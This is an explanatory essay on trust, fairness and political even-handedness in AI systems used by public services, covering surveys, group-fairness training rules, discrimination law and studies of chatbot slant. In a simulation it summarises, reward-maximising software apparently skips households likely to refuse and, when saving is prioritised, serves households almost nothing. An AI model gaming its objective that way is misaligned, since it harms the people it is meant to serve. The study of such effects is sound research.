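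Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that it is sometimes right to distrust a system even when it has passed every technical test. In their example, independent agencies have certified software that estimates a person's risk of future illness, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. Customers have good reason to distrust the software because the insurer would profit from overestimating their risks, even if it never does so. Better software would not remove that incentive. This resembles a conflict of purpose, and a public body that uses a screener to cut spending has a similar incentive.

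On this view, distrust is about both the system and how an organisation uses it. A person can also trust and distrust the same system at once. A claimant might trust the screener to add up her earnings but not to judge whether she is lying.

People may miss out on useful systems while they wait for their doubts to fade. Paaßen and colleagues accept that this worry is reasonable, especially because their idea of healthy distrust includes unease that people can't yet explain, but they argue that past discrimination and surveillance justify taking time to deliberate. Their argument is more convincing for a new fraud screener, which a ministry can usually postpone, than for software that finds cancers early, where patients may die during the delay.

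They also acknowledge that distrust may do little to protect people who have to use a system anyway. A ministry therefore can't rely on the public's wariness as a safeguard.

### When distrust rests on a false belief

Distrust can also be mistaken and harmful to the people who hold it. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* compares research from several countries. Distrust of vaccines seems to come from accurate information about local vaccine scandals in China and from misinformation about the dangers of vaccines in Japan. A survey might record the same level of distrust in both countries, but Chinese parents need a safer vaccine supply and proof that it is safe, whereas correct information might be enough for some Japanese parents. In the Japanese research, about a fifth of parents changed their minds after receiving information.

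Suppose a rumour spreads that the clinic-booking software reports patients to the immigration authorities. The rumour is false, because the health service has barred any such use of its records. But a woman with diabetes hears it, stops booking appointments and loses some of her sight, which is far worse than anything that would have happened to her from using the software.

Her distrust may have been justified even though the rumour was false. If the service had passed on patients' addresses five years earlier, she had good evidence for her belief, and the service should show what has changed and who enforces the new rule. If it had never done so and the rumour came from an anonymous message, her evidence was poor, and the service may only need to correct the rumour, preferably through somebody she already trusts.

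An office can use five questions to tell these cases apart.

1. *What exactly do people expect to go wrong?* "They pass our addresses to the police" is a claim that somebody can check. If it is true, the office should change what it does.
2. *Has this office, or one like it, done the same thing before?* If so, the distrust may be reasonable even if the claim is now false.
3. *What does the distrust itself rely on?* Paaßen and colleagues observe that anyone who distrusts one thing must trust something else. A bricklayer who trusts his own experience of the reader has better grounds than someone who trusts a forwarded message.
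4. *Is distrust higher among people the system has failed?* If it is, people are probably responding to how the system treats them. If people whom it has served well distrust it just as much, the cause may lie elsewhere.
5. *What evidence would change people's minds?* The office should ask this before it publishes anything, then provide the evidence and see whether opinions move.

None of these questions can settle whether distrust is justified. People may not know that a system has failed them. If a screener rejects their claim, for example, they may assume they were not eligible. They may also keep their opinion after an audit because the office chose an auditor they have no reason to believe. And the office has an interest in the answer, since calling people misinformed costs less than repairing a system. An independent body should therefore ask the questions, and it should check whether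 people are misinformed before it corrects them.

People whose distrust is unfounded still need the service. The woman with diabetes needs a way to book that she is willing to use now, whether or not she later comes to trust the software.

### How surveys can mislead

Many surveys ask about AI too generally to help a designer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which about 39% dealt with AI in general and only 8% with public administration. The OECD asks how agencies could use AI in the future, and warns that for many respondents "AI" may be a broad shorthand shaped by the media or by their general trust in government. Someone who says she distrusts AI may be thinking of a film, a chatbot or a politician. An office should name the system and the task, for example by asking "Would you count on this service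 to decide your claim correctly?" instead of "Do you trust AI?"

The word "trust" can mean different things to different people. In *A qualitative study of behavioral and social drivers of COVID-19 vaccine confidence*, researchers interviewed unvaccinated Americans, some of whom thought that doctors were trying to be truthful but had incomplete information. Asked "Do you trust your doctor?", such a person might say yes because the doctor is honest, or no because the doctor could be wrong. *Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic* separates *mistrust*, a cautious scepticism, from *distrust*, a settled dissatisfaction, and predicts that distrust will make people avoid vaccines but that mistrust will not necessarily do so. A single survey question about trust would combine the two.

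It helps to ask separately about honesty, competence and purpose, and to find out first how people in each community understand the questions. Before Chile joined the OECD survey in 2023, its finance ministry interviewed people to test the Spanish wording. The OECD reports that the interviews showed that terms such as "public consultations" needed explaining.

Distrustful people may also decline to answer. Suppose 500 of an office's 1,000 claimants trust it and 500 don't. If 60% of those who trust it answer its survey but only 30% of the others do, the office receives 300 trusting answers and 150 distrustful ones. It will conclude that 67% of claimants trust it, when only 50% do.

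Most of the OECD's national surveys could have this problem, because they used online panels of people who had signed up to take part in market research. In Ireland, for example, the *Background Notes* from the national statistics office (CSO) describe selecting 6,000 people from such a panel, and the OECD counts 2,194 responses. The survey companies set quotas for age, sex, education and region, which corrects some imbalances but can't correct for trust. If the less educated people who join panels are more trusting than those who don't, a survey with the right number of them will still overstate that group's trust. The quotas were also sometimes hard to fill, and the OECD says that less educated people remained underrepresented in Costa Rica, Bulgaria and Croatia after weighting.

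An office can reduce the problem by asking an advice charity to run the survey, promising that answers will not be added to claimants' files, and visiting some of the people who did not reply. If people who answer only after a third reminder are much less trusting than people who answer at once, those who never answer may be even less trusting.

Finally, what people say about trust may not match what they do. Take-up is weak evidence of trust or distrust, because people may use a system they distrust if they feel they have no choice, as with India's gas check, and people who trust a clinic may stay away because they can't leave work. An office should ask people who use a system whether they felt they had a choice, and people who don't what stopped them.

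Watching what people actually choose reveals more. Suppose the clinic lets patients book by app or by telephone, with the same appointments and waiting time. If 10% of patients vaccinated in the country choose the telephone but 60% of those vaccinated abroad do, the second group may distrust the app. Or they may find it hard to read, or have learned that only a person can correct their records. The clinic should ask them why they chose the telephone before deciding what to fix.

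## Choosing a rule when groups' interests conflict

Testing can show that a system serves one group worse than another, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Sometimes the system's builders can fix the problem without making results worse for the other group. When they can't, they have to choose whose results matter more, and they make that choice, knowingly or not, when they decide what the software should maximise.

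### Three designs for one service

Suppose a health service is building an assistant that answers medical questions for 1,000 people. Of these, 900 read the national language easily and 100 find it hard. The service has scored three designs by how much each would help a person over a year, with zero meaning no help.

| Design | Each of the 900 fluent readers | Each of the 100 weaker readers | Average |
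|---|---|---|---|
| X: long, detailed answers | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Y: plain language | 9 | 6 | 8.7 |
| Z: very short, simple answers | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

If the goal is the highest average, the service should choose X. If the goal is the best result for whichever group does worst, it should choose Z, because nobody gets less than 7. If the goal is the highest average that still guarantees everyone at least 5 points, it should choose Y.

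Suppose the service chooses X and all 100 weaker readers give up on it. Their score drops to zero, but the average falls only to 9.0, still higher than Y's. A manager who watches only the average has no reason to change anything. If the manager counts only the people still using the assistant, the average rises to 10.

### The moral case for each rule

Maximising the average treats a point as equally valuable whoever receives it. Moving from X to Y would take 900 points from the fluent readers and give only 400 to the weaker ones. The economist John Harsanyi defended averages by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being anybody. That person would expect 9.2 points from X and 8.7 from Y. But the weaker readers actually get 2 points under X, and the same people may lose out again when the next public system maximises its own average.

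Computer scientists call the worst-off rule "Rawlsian". Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would want its basic institutions to make the worst-off as well off as possible, though he did not propose this as a rule for individual programs. The rule protects the people least able to cope with a bad service, but it does not limit how much others must give up. In moving from Y to Z, the fluent readers lose 1,800 points and the weaker ones gain 100, and the rule would require the same loss if there were only one weaker reader.

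A compromise is to multiply the weaker readers' points by a weight above 1 before adding them to everyone else's. X has the highest total if the weight is below 2.25, Y if it is between 2.25 and 18, and Z if it is above 18. A service that prefers Z to Y on these grounds should be ready to defend a weight above 18.

A guaranteed floor suits public services well, because the law often entitles people to something definite. But it's hard to decide where to set the floor. A floor of 1 would allow X, a floor of 6.5 would require Z, and none of the designs would meet a floor of 8. A service could also set the floor low enough to permit the design it already wanted. This is harder to do when the floor describes a result, such as "every user can find out which symptoms need an ambulance".

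The floor can also be set at what each group has now. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes a training rule that leaves no group worse off than under a baseline model, provided the baseline is one of the available models. If the assistant replaces a telephone line that gave weaker readers 4 points, this kind of floor rules out X. But it also protects any unfair advantage a group already has.

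Equal error rates are most appealing when the errors are burdens that the state imposes. Honest claimants should arguably face the same risk of a false accusation, whichever groups they belong to. The office usually can't equalise every type of error, so it still has to choose which ones to equalise. Equality is less convincing as the only goal, because a service can achieve it by making people worse off. A fourth design that gave everyone 3 points would be equal, but both groups would prefer Y. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group to prevent levelling down.

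Finally, the service could build separate designs. If it offered both X and Z, the fluent readers would get 10 points and the weaker readers 7, for an average of 9.7. Neither group would do better under any single design. The groups' interests conflicted only because everyone had to read the same text. But separate designs cost more, and the version for the smaller group may have less data to learn from and get less attention. Separate designs also can't help when groups compete for a fixed supply, such as a clinic's 50 appointments.

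A public body should therefore look for a separate route first. If there isn't one, the easiest rule to defend is usually to set a minimum that every group must receive, then choose the option with the highest average among those that meet it. This rule lets the body meet its obligations to everyone without requiring unlimited sacrifices for small gains.

### Building the rule into training

A machine-learning model learns by reducing a number called the *loss*, which measures how badly it is doing. In the example, a person's loss is the number of points by which they fall short of 10. X has a loss of 0 for fluent readers and 8 for weaker readers, Y has losses of 1 and 4, and Z has 3 and 3. Each rule combines these losses differently.

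| What training minimises | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss: 0.9 × fluent + 0.1 × weaker | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | X |
| Weighted loss: 0.5 × fluent + 0.5 × weaker | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Y |
| Worst-group loss: the larger of the two | 8 | 4 | 3 | Z |
| Average loss, with neither group's loss above 5 | Not allowed | 1.3 | 3.0 | Y |

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a team that never discusses how to weigh groups' interests has still chosen a rule. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) warns that a model with a low average loss can still work poorly for some groups, especially those with few training examples.

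The usual method for reducing the worst group's loss is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. It looks for the model *f* that achieves

min over *f* of max over *λ* of Σ *λ*<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>(*f*)

Here *L*<sub>g</sub>(*f*) is the model's average loss on group *g*, and the weights *λ*<sub>g</sub> describe a possible mix of groups, so they add up to 1. The formula selects the model that has the lowest average loss under the least favourable mix. That mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the highest group loss. In practice, training repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss and then adjusts the model.

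Designers can also add a penalty for unfairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, minimise

(1 − *λ*) × decision-maker's loss + *λ* × unfairness

In this formula, *λ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight fairness gets. "Unfairness" can mean the gap between two groups' losses or the loss of the worse-off group, so designers must choose between equality and the worst-off rule before they choose *λ*.

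Giving a group more weight is different from collecting more data about it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out that designers can oversample a group without giving its errors any extra moral weight. It also warns that increasing a group's weight beyond the point where the groups are equal can open a gap in the other direction.

### What fairer rules cost in accuracy

If an existing system is poor, it may be possible to make it fairer without making it less accurate. American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, but they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, mainly because assessors have too little information. Owners of cheap homes therefore pay more tax relative to what their homes are worth. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 26 million sales to compare models given three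 facts about each property with models given more. The additional facts significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

They also added public neighbourhood data to the counties' existing valuations. Of the 238 counties where both measures changed significantly, 229 improved on both. An agency that already has excellent data might gain less. Correcting mainly the valuations of expensive homes can also improve overall accuracy while making the tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

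A penalty can also narrow the gap in error rates between groups with little loss of accuracy. The 2026 paper *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* tested one on the COMPAS data about American defendants and reports that the gap fell from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%.

Training for the worst group has more varied results. The table shows figures from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which compares ordinary training with group DRO on medical data. The chest X-ray figures reproduce an earlier benchmark.

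| Data | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 88.6% | 78.9% | 41.7% | 74.5% |
| Intensive-care records | 80.0% | 79.3% | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| Heart-patient registry | 95.1% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

On the X-rays, group DRO greatly improved results for the worst-served group but lowered average accuracy by almost 10 points. On the intensive-care records, it lowered average accuracy by less than one point. On the heart registry, average accuracy fell and so did results for the worst-served group, which the method is meant to improve.

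The high accuracy on the registry data is also misleading, because few patients had the outcome the model was meant to predict. In a further test, the ordinarily trained model found only about 2% of the patients who had it. Choosing a fairer rule won't help if accuracy is the wrong measure.

Group DRO also protects only the groups designers have named. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that it can leave an omitted group worse off than ordinary training would. Their method needs no group labels and concentrates on cases that were difficult for the first model. It raised accuracy for the worst-performing group to 75.3% on the X-rays and 78.2% on the intensive-care records, where average accuracy was 79.6% and 81.0%, respectively. Designers who are unsure they have identified every important group may prefer this method.

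Equalising error rates has sometimes harmed everyone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, set separate thresholds for each group so that their true positive and false positive rates would match. On four tasks using US census survey data, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Giving equal weight to people with and without the predicted outcome reduced these losses to 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. The method can equalise the groups only at a level achievable for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so it tends to make predictions worse for the others. A careful auditor would have rejected most of these models, since only 1.7% of the apparent improvements kept accuracy within a percentage point of the original.

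Something similar happened outside the laboratory when a discrimination settlement led Meta to change how it delivers adverts for opportunities such as jobs and housing. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the change reduced the disparities that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

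Separate thresholds are most useful when the original gap is large. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied them to models in areas including lending, health and education. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the groups' rates of positive predictions had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the rates had differed by less than 5 points. In the other five large-gap cases, the thresholds narrowed the gap when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. An office should try both changes before it rejects the method, and should leave a small gap alone unless it has good evidence that thresholds will help.

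### When people respond to the rule

These accuracy figures are calculated as if the population stays the same, but decisions change people's lives. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. Valdrighi and colleagues model a lender whose decisions affect the applicants it sees later. They find that a rule that looks costly on old data can turn out better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group.

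Under the worst-off rule, this happens if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Under a rule that equalises the groups, the lender may also accept fewer advantaged applicants, so its gains from one group must outweigh its losses from the other. However, accuracy can mislead a lender that judges itself by it, because accuracy can improve when applicants become poorer and are easier to reject correctly.

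People can also refuse to take part. In *Do You Trust the Process?*, Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025) simulated an organisation that distributes useful goods, such as solar panels or cooking stoves, to 15 households in a social network. Each household starts with a random level of trust between 0 and 1, and the simulation runs for 25 rounds.

1. The organisation offers each household a service of a certain quality, within a fixed total budget.
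2. Each household accepts with a probability equal to its trust. A household with a trust of 0.3 refuses seven offers in ten.
3. The household calculates its benefit, based on the average quality of the services it has received.
4. It compares its benefit with its neighbours'. Perceived fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when they have all benefited equally.
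5. It updates its trust:

new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8 × benefit + 0.2 × fairness)

For example, a household that starts the round with a trust of 0.8, and has a benefit of 0.1 and a perceived fairness of 0.5, ends it with a trust of 0.49. It will now refuse about half of its offers, up from one in five.

The organisation uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries many ways of distributing the service and learns which earn the highest reward. The reward depends on how well the organisation serves households and how much of the budget it saves. The researchers varied the importance of saving from 0 to 1 and the households' average starting trust from 0.20 to 0.80. They ran each combination five times and compared three policies.

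| Policy | What the software knows about trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-unaware | Nothing | The baseline for comparison |
| Trust-aware | Each household's starting trust, who accepts, and how trust changes | Clear differences only when saving and serving mattered equally |
| Learned-trust | Only who accepts, and how trust changes | Usually more fairness and trust, but less success for the organisation |

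The organisation's priorities affected the results under every policy. When saving was its top priority, the organisation met its goals by giving households almost nothing, and they lost trust in it. When saving was a low priority, it served many households, and did much better if they trusted it from the start.

When saving and serving mattered equally, the effects of the trust-aware policy depended on starting trust. If starting trust was low, the organisation did better than with the trust-unaware policy, but fairness and trust did not improve. The researchers suspect that the software used trust levels to skip households that were likely to refuse. If starting trust was high, fairness and trust improved but the organisation did worse. The learned-trust policy estimated trust from households' answers, and the researchers think its cautious estimates kept it from favouring one or two households.

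They also tested a quota with the trust-aware policy, reducing the organisation's reward whenever it served fewer than half the households. When saving and serving mattered equally, fairness and trust rose but the organisation did worse. When saving mattered somewhat less, both the organisation and the households gained. But when saving mattered most, the organisation responded by helping a few households unevenly, and fairness and trust fell. A quota on the number of people served may therefore need a minimum quality of service as well.

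These results follow from the researchers' assumptions and don't show whether real people behave this way. The trust levels are invented, and the researchers chose the numbers in the update rule. With those numbers, if 15 households share a budget of 1 equally, each one's trust settles at about 0.25 at best, while an isolated household that gets nothing settles at about 0.20 because it has no neighbours to envy. Few real families would find those two situations so similar. Real people also refuse services for reasons other than distrust, and they often need a service too much to refuse it.

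Still, the simulation shows a risk that a public body can check for. If an office knows which groups tend to refuse its offers, software that maximises acceptances may stop making offers to those groups. The office can count both offers and acceptances for each group, and run a small pilot to learn how people really respond.

### The cost of distrusting an honest person

A benefits screener can mistakenly pay someone who isn't entitled or refuse someone who is. Offices tend to notice wrongful payments because they cost money, but wrongful refusals do much more harm to claimants. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argues that people distrust AI partly because its designers have made it so ready to distrust them. The paper's remedy is *humble trust*, an idea from the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, a co-author. It means doubting your own judgements of other people, being curious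 about who would respond well to being trusted, and committing to avoid distrusting honest people.

Misplaced distrust can do lasting harm. People resent false accusations and may lose the motivation to prove themselves. In Britain, faulty accounting software made it look as though people running Post Office branches had stolen money, leading to more than 700 prosecutions. One decision can also influence others, as when a landlord or employer uses a credit score. The mistake can also go unnoticed, because someone who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, so the lender's records contain no evidence that the refusal was wrong.

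Humble trust would change three parts of a system. The first is its *features*, the information it uses. Some honest people look doubtful only because they have unusual lives or sparse records. Lenders in Kenya have used mobile-phone data to assess people without bank accounts. A system could collect more evidence while its assessment is uncertain, though this may mean more surveillance of people who already have to reveal a great deal.

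The second is its *labels*, the outcomes it learns from. An office could approve a random selection of borderline applicants it would otherwise have refused, and track the outcomes. This costs some money but shows how often the refusals are wrong. Randomly refusing people who seem entitled would be much harder to justify.

The third is the *threshold*, the score at which the system approves a claim. Suppose a wrong payment costs an office £300 and a wrong refusal costs it £100 in paperwork. If the probability that a claimant is entitled is *p*, paying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × £300 and refusing has an expected cost of *p* × £100. Paying is cheaper for the office only when *p* is above 75%. But if a wrong refusal also does £800 of harm to the claimant, its full cost is £900, and the office should pay whenever *p* is above 25%.

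This makes a big difference to people with thin records. If 100 new arrivals each have a 60% chance of being entitled, an office that counts only its own costs would refuse them all, because wrongly refusing 60 people costs it £6,000 and wrongly paying 40 costs £12,000. Once it also counts the harm to claimants, refusing them all costs £54,000, so it should pay them.

Knowles and colleagues also suggest that software should pass uncertain cases to a person. This is often better than either automatic answer, provided the person has time to investigate. They have not tested their theory of public distrust, and a more generous threshold might not make people trust the system, but the case for counting claimants' losses doesn't depend on gaining that trust.

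### Legal limits on treating groups differently

Discrimination law can make it risky both to ignore a gap between groups and to correct it directly. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, as Narla describes it, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's is treated as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer's test passes 50% of one group and 35% of another, the ratio is 70%, which may be a problem. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different pass marks on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer would need a better test, or a good reason for using the existing one.

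European Union law makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows it only in limited circumstances. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and an organisation can justify this if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. A designer therefore can't assume that a real statistical difference between groups makes separate treatment lawful.

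Some laws require different treatment for some groups. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public services to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a benefits office may have to offer them a different way to apply.

Legal protection depends on what divides the groups as well as on the country. Discrimination statutes often do not cover income or vaccination status, although a rule based on either may indirectly affect a protected group, such as disabled people. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include property and political opinion, but only in matters connected with the Convention's other rights, and governments can sometimes justify a difference in treatment.

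How designers implement a rule may therefore matter as much as the rule itself. Separate thresholds require the system to know each person's group when it makes a decision. Group DRO uses group labels during training, but designers can then apply the same model to everyone. That may be easier to defend, although they would still need legal advice on using the labels. It's often simpler to base differences in treatment on a person's circumstances or choices. A benefits office can give anyone with irregular earnings more time to send in payslips, and the health service can let anyone choose the simpler answers without asking how well they read.

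## Answering the public on questions that divide it

Separate designs can settle a dispute about how long or simple an answer should be, but they help less when people disagree about what the answer should say. A health service's chatbot may have to advise both people who think vaccination is a duty and people who think it is dangerous, and either group may stop using it if it seems to side with the other.

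A slant would matter even if nobody noticed it. University of Washington researchers asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from an ordinary, a liberal-biased or a conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. People from both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean the same way as the chatbot. If a ministry ran a chatbot like that, the government would be shaping the opinions of the citizens who are supposed to control it.

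### Values, evidence and settled facts

People disagree about public questions for different reasons, and a good answer depends on the reason.

- *Contested values.* Should schools require pupils to be vaccinated? One parent may care more about parental choice and another about classmates with weak immune systems.
- *Contested evidence.* Does the death penalty deter murder? The question has a true answer, but researchers have not established what it is.
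- *Settled facts that one group rejects.* Does the measles vaccine cause autism? Large studies have found that it does not, but some parents believe that it does.

A rough way to sort a question is to ask whether a study could resolve it. If no study could, the question is about values. If a good enough study could but nobody has done one, the evidence is contested. If researchers have done such studies, the fact is settled, even if one group doesn't accept the findings.

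Neutrality, meaning presenting both sides without favouring either, suits contested values, because a health service has no special authority over how much parental choice should count. It works less well for contested evidence. If eight good studies find a benefit and two find none, giving each side a paragraph hides the difference. The chatbot should instead describe how strong the evidence is, even if that helps one side. On settled facts, neutrality is misleading, and it does the most harm to people who reject the fact, because they are the most likely to act on the mistake.

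The political scientist Andrew Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* gives an example of misplaced neutrality. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that each person should decide for themselves. The opposite mistake is to present a value judgment as a fact, for example by telling a parent that science requires compulsory vaccination.

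Many questions combine established facts, uncertainty and value judgements. "Should I vaccinate my child?" involves the known risks of the illness, uncertainty about how long protection lasts, and a judgement about how much to do for other people's children. A chatbot can answer each part differently as long as it makes clear which is which.

Hall admits that deciding when evidence is settled is enormously difficult. He wants developers to state publicly when their models default to neutrality and when they assert a conclusion. A health service could do this by publishing a list of the claims it treats as settled, with the evidence for each and the date of its next review.

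### Why ordinary training follows the majority

Most chatbots learn how to answer from people's ratings. Raters pick the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which argues for compulsory vaccination in schools, and 30 prefer answer B, which argues against it. The usual method chooses scores so that

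share preferring A = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>)

where *d* is A's score minus B's. Here *d* is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The scores don't record who preferred which answer or why. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would give answer A to everybody, and it would do the same if just 51 of the 100 raters preferred A.

Developers soften this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this training, the training brings the odds of A over B to (70/30)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* at 1, the chatbot gives answer A 70% of the time. With *β* at 0.1, it gives answer A 99.98% of the time and almost never gives the minority's answer.

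*Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how well language models follow the values of different organisations, warns that training on pooled preferences may build in a single consensus view. That view may not be the public's, because it reflects the majority of raters. If seven in ten raters are liberals in a country that is evenly split, the chatbot will learn to give answers that liberals prefer.

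### Four ways to answer a divided public

Researchers use the term *pluralistic alignment* for attempts to make AI serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three forms. A fourth approach, often called *bridging*, favours answers that people on opposing sides rate well. The table shows how each would handle the question about compulsory vaccination if 70% of the public were in favour.

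| Design | What people get |
|---|---|
| Range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism) | Everyone gets the main arguments on both sides |
| Adapting to the user (steerable pluralism) | Someone who puts parental choice first gets an answer that starts from that value |
| Matching public opinion (distributional pluralism) | About seven in ten people get a yes, and three in ten get a no |
| Bridging | Everyone gets the answer that supporters and opponents both rate well |

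The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. In one method, several models, each trained to represent a different community, comment on a question, and another model merges their comments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to produce the answer by itself. With either method, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. The answers also tend to be long, which is a disadvantage for people who find reading hard.

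The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personalisation in steerable pluralism, which developers can achieve by training on the preferences of a particular group or user. This approach is valuable when someone wants help within their own values. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who asks about surgery without a blood transfusion needs to know the available options and their risks rather than debate the doctrine.

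A chatbot that adapts its answers to people's values may end up telling them what they want to hear. It may also wrongly guess someone's values from their spelling or postcode. A public body can reduce both risks by having the chatbot adapt only to values that people have stated, and never change the facts to suit them.

Distributional pluralism is useful for research because a model whose answers match those of a population may help predict survey results. Researchers test the match by comparing models' answers with opinion polls. The approach makes little sense for a chatbot that advises individuals, because each person would get one side of the argument at random. It would be worse still for settled facts. If 20% of the public believed that the measles vaccine causes autism, the chatbot would have to tell about one person in five that it does.

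Bridging changes how ratings are combined. In this example, supporters make up 70% of the raters and score answers from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for compulsory vaccination | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Argues against it | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Gives the best arguments on both sides | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Training on the average rating would choose the first answer, while choosing by the lower rating, which applies the worst-off rule to answers, would choose the third. The social media platform X does something similar with its Community Notes, where a correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

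Bridging can favor answers that both sides like because they are vague, or because they are comforting and false. A health service should therefore check drafts for accuracy before anyone rates them. For contested values, a sensible default is to give the range of reasonable views, use bridging to choose between drafts, and adapt the answer when a user asks.

### How slanted chatbots seem to Republicans and Democrats

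The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. Harrison (2025) describes the study in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest.

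One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. Its answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave a more neutral answer, with strong arguments on both sides and a note that the states remain divided.

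The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. People found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the models. In a later round, in the summer of 2025, partisans rated slanted answers higher when they shared the slant, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest. This is encouraging for bridging because it suggests that some answers appeal to both sides, at least on questions about values.

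Perceived slant is a poor guide for other questions. The researchers chose topics on which people weigh values differently, and Hall warns that people may find a false answer neutral and a true one biased. A health service that adjusted its answers until nobody saw a slant in them might stop saying that the measles vaccine is safe. Neutrality can also favour the status quo, which is a slant to anyone who wants change.

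### Tests of even-handedness

Surveys like this are expensive, so developers also use automated tests. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic instructs its chatbot Claude to use neutral terms, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view well enough that its holders would recognise it as their own. The company's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and an AI grader judges whether the model helped both equally well.

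The Washington Post ran a different test in June 2026, described in Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Post asked six models political questions and counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table combines the Post's results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, with Anthropic's, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

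| Company | Even-handed in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The tests put the four companies in the same order but differ widely on how large the problem appears. They used different models, all of which now have successors, but the difference in method probably explains more of the gap. The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which barely leaves room for one argument. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both present two sides more often when they can write more. A health service that limits its chatbot to short text messages may therefore unintentionally make its answers more one-sided.

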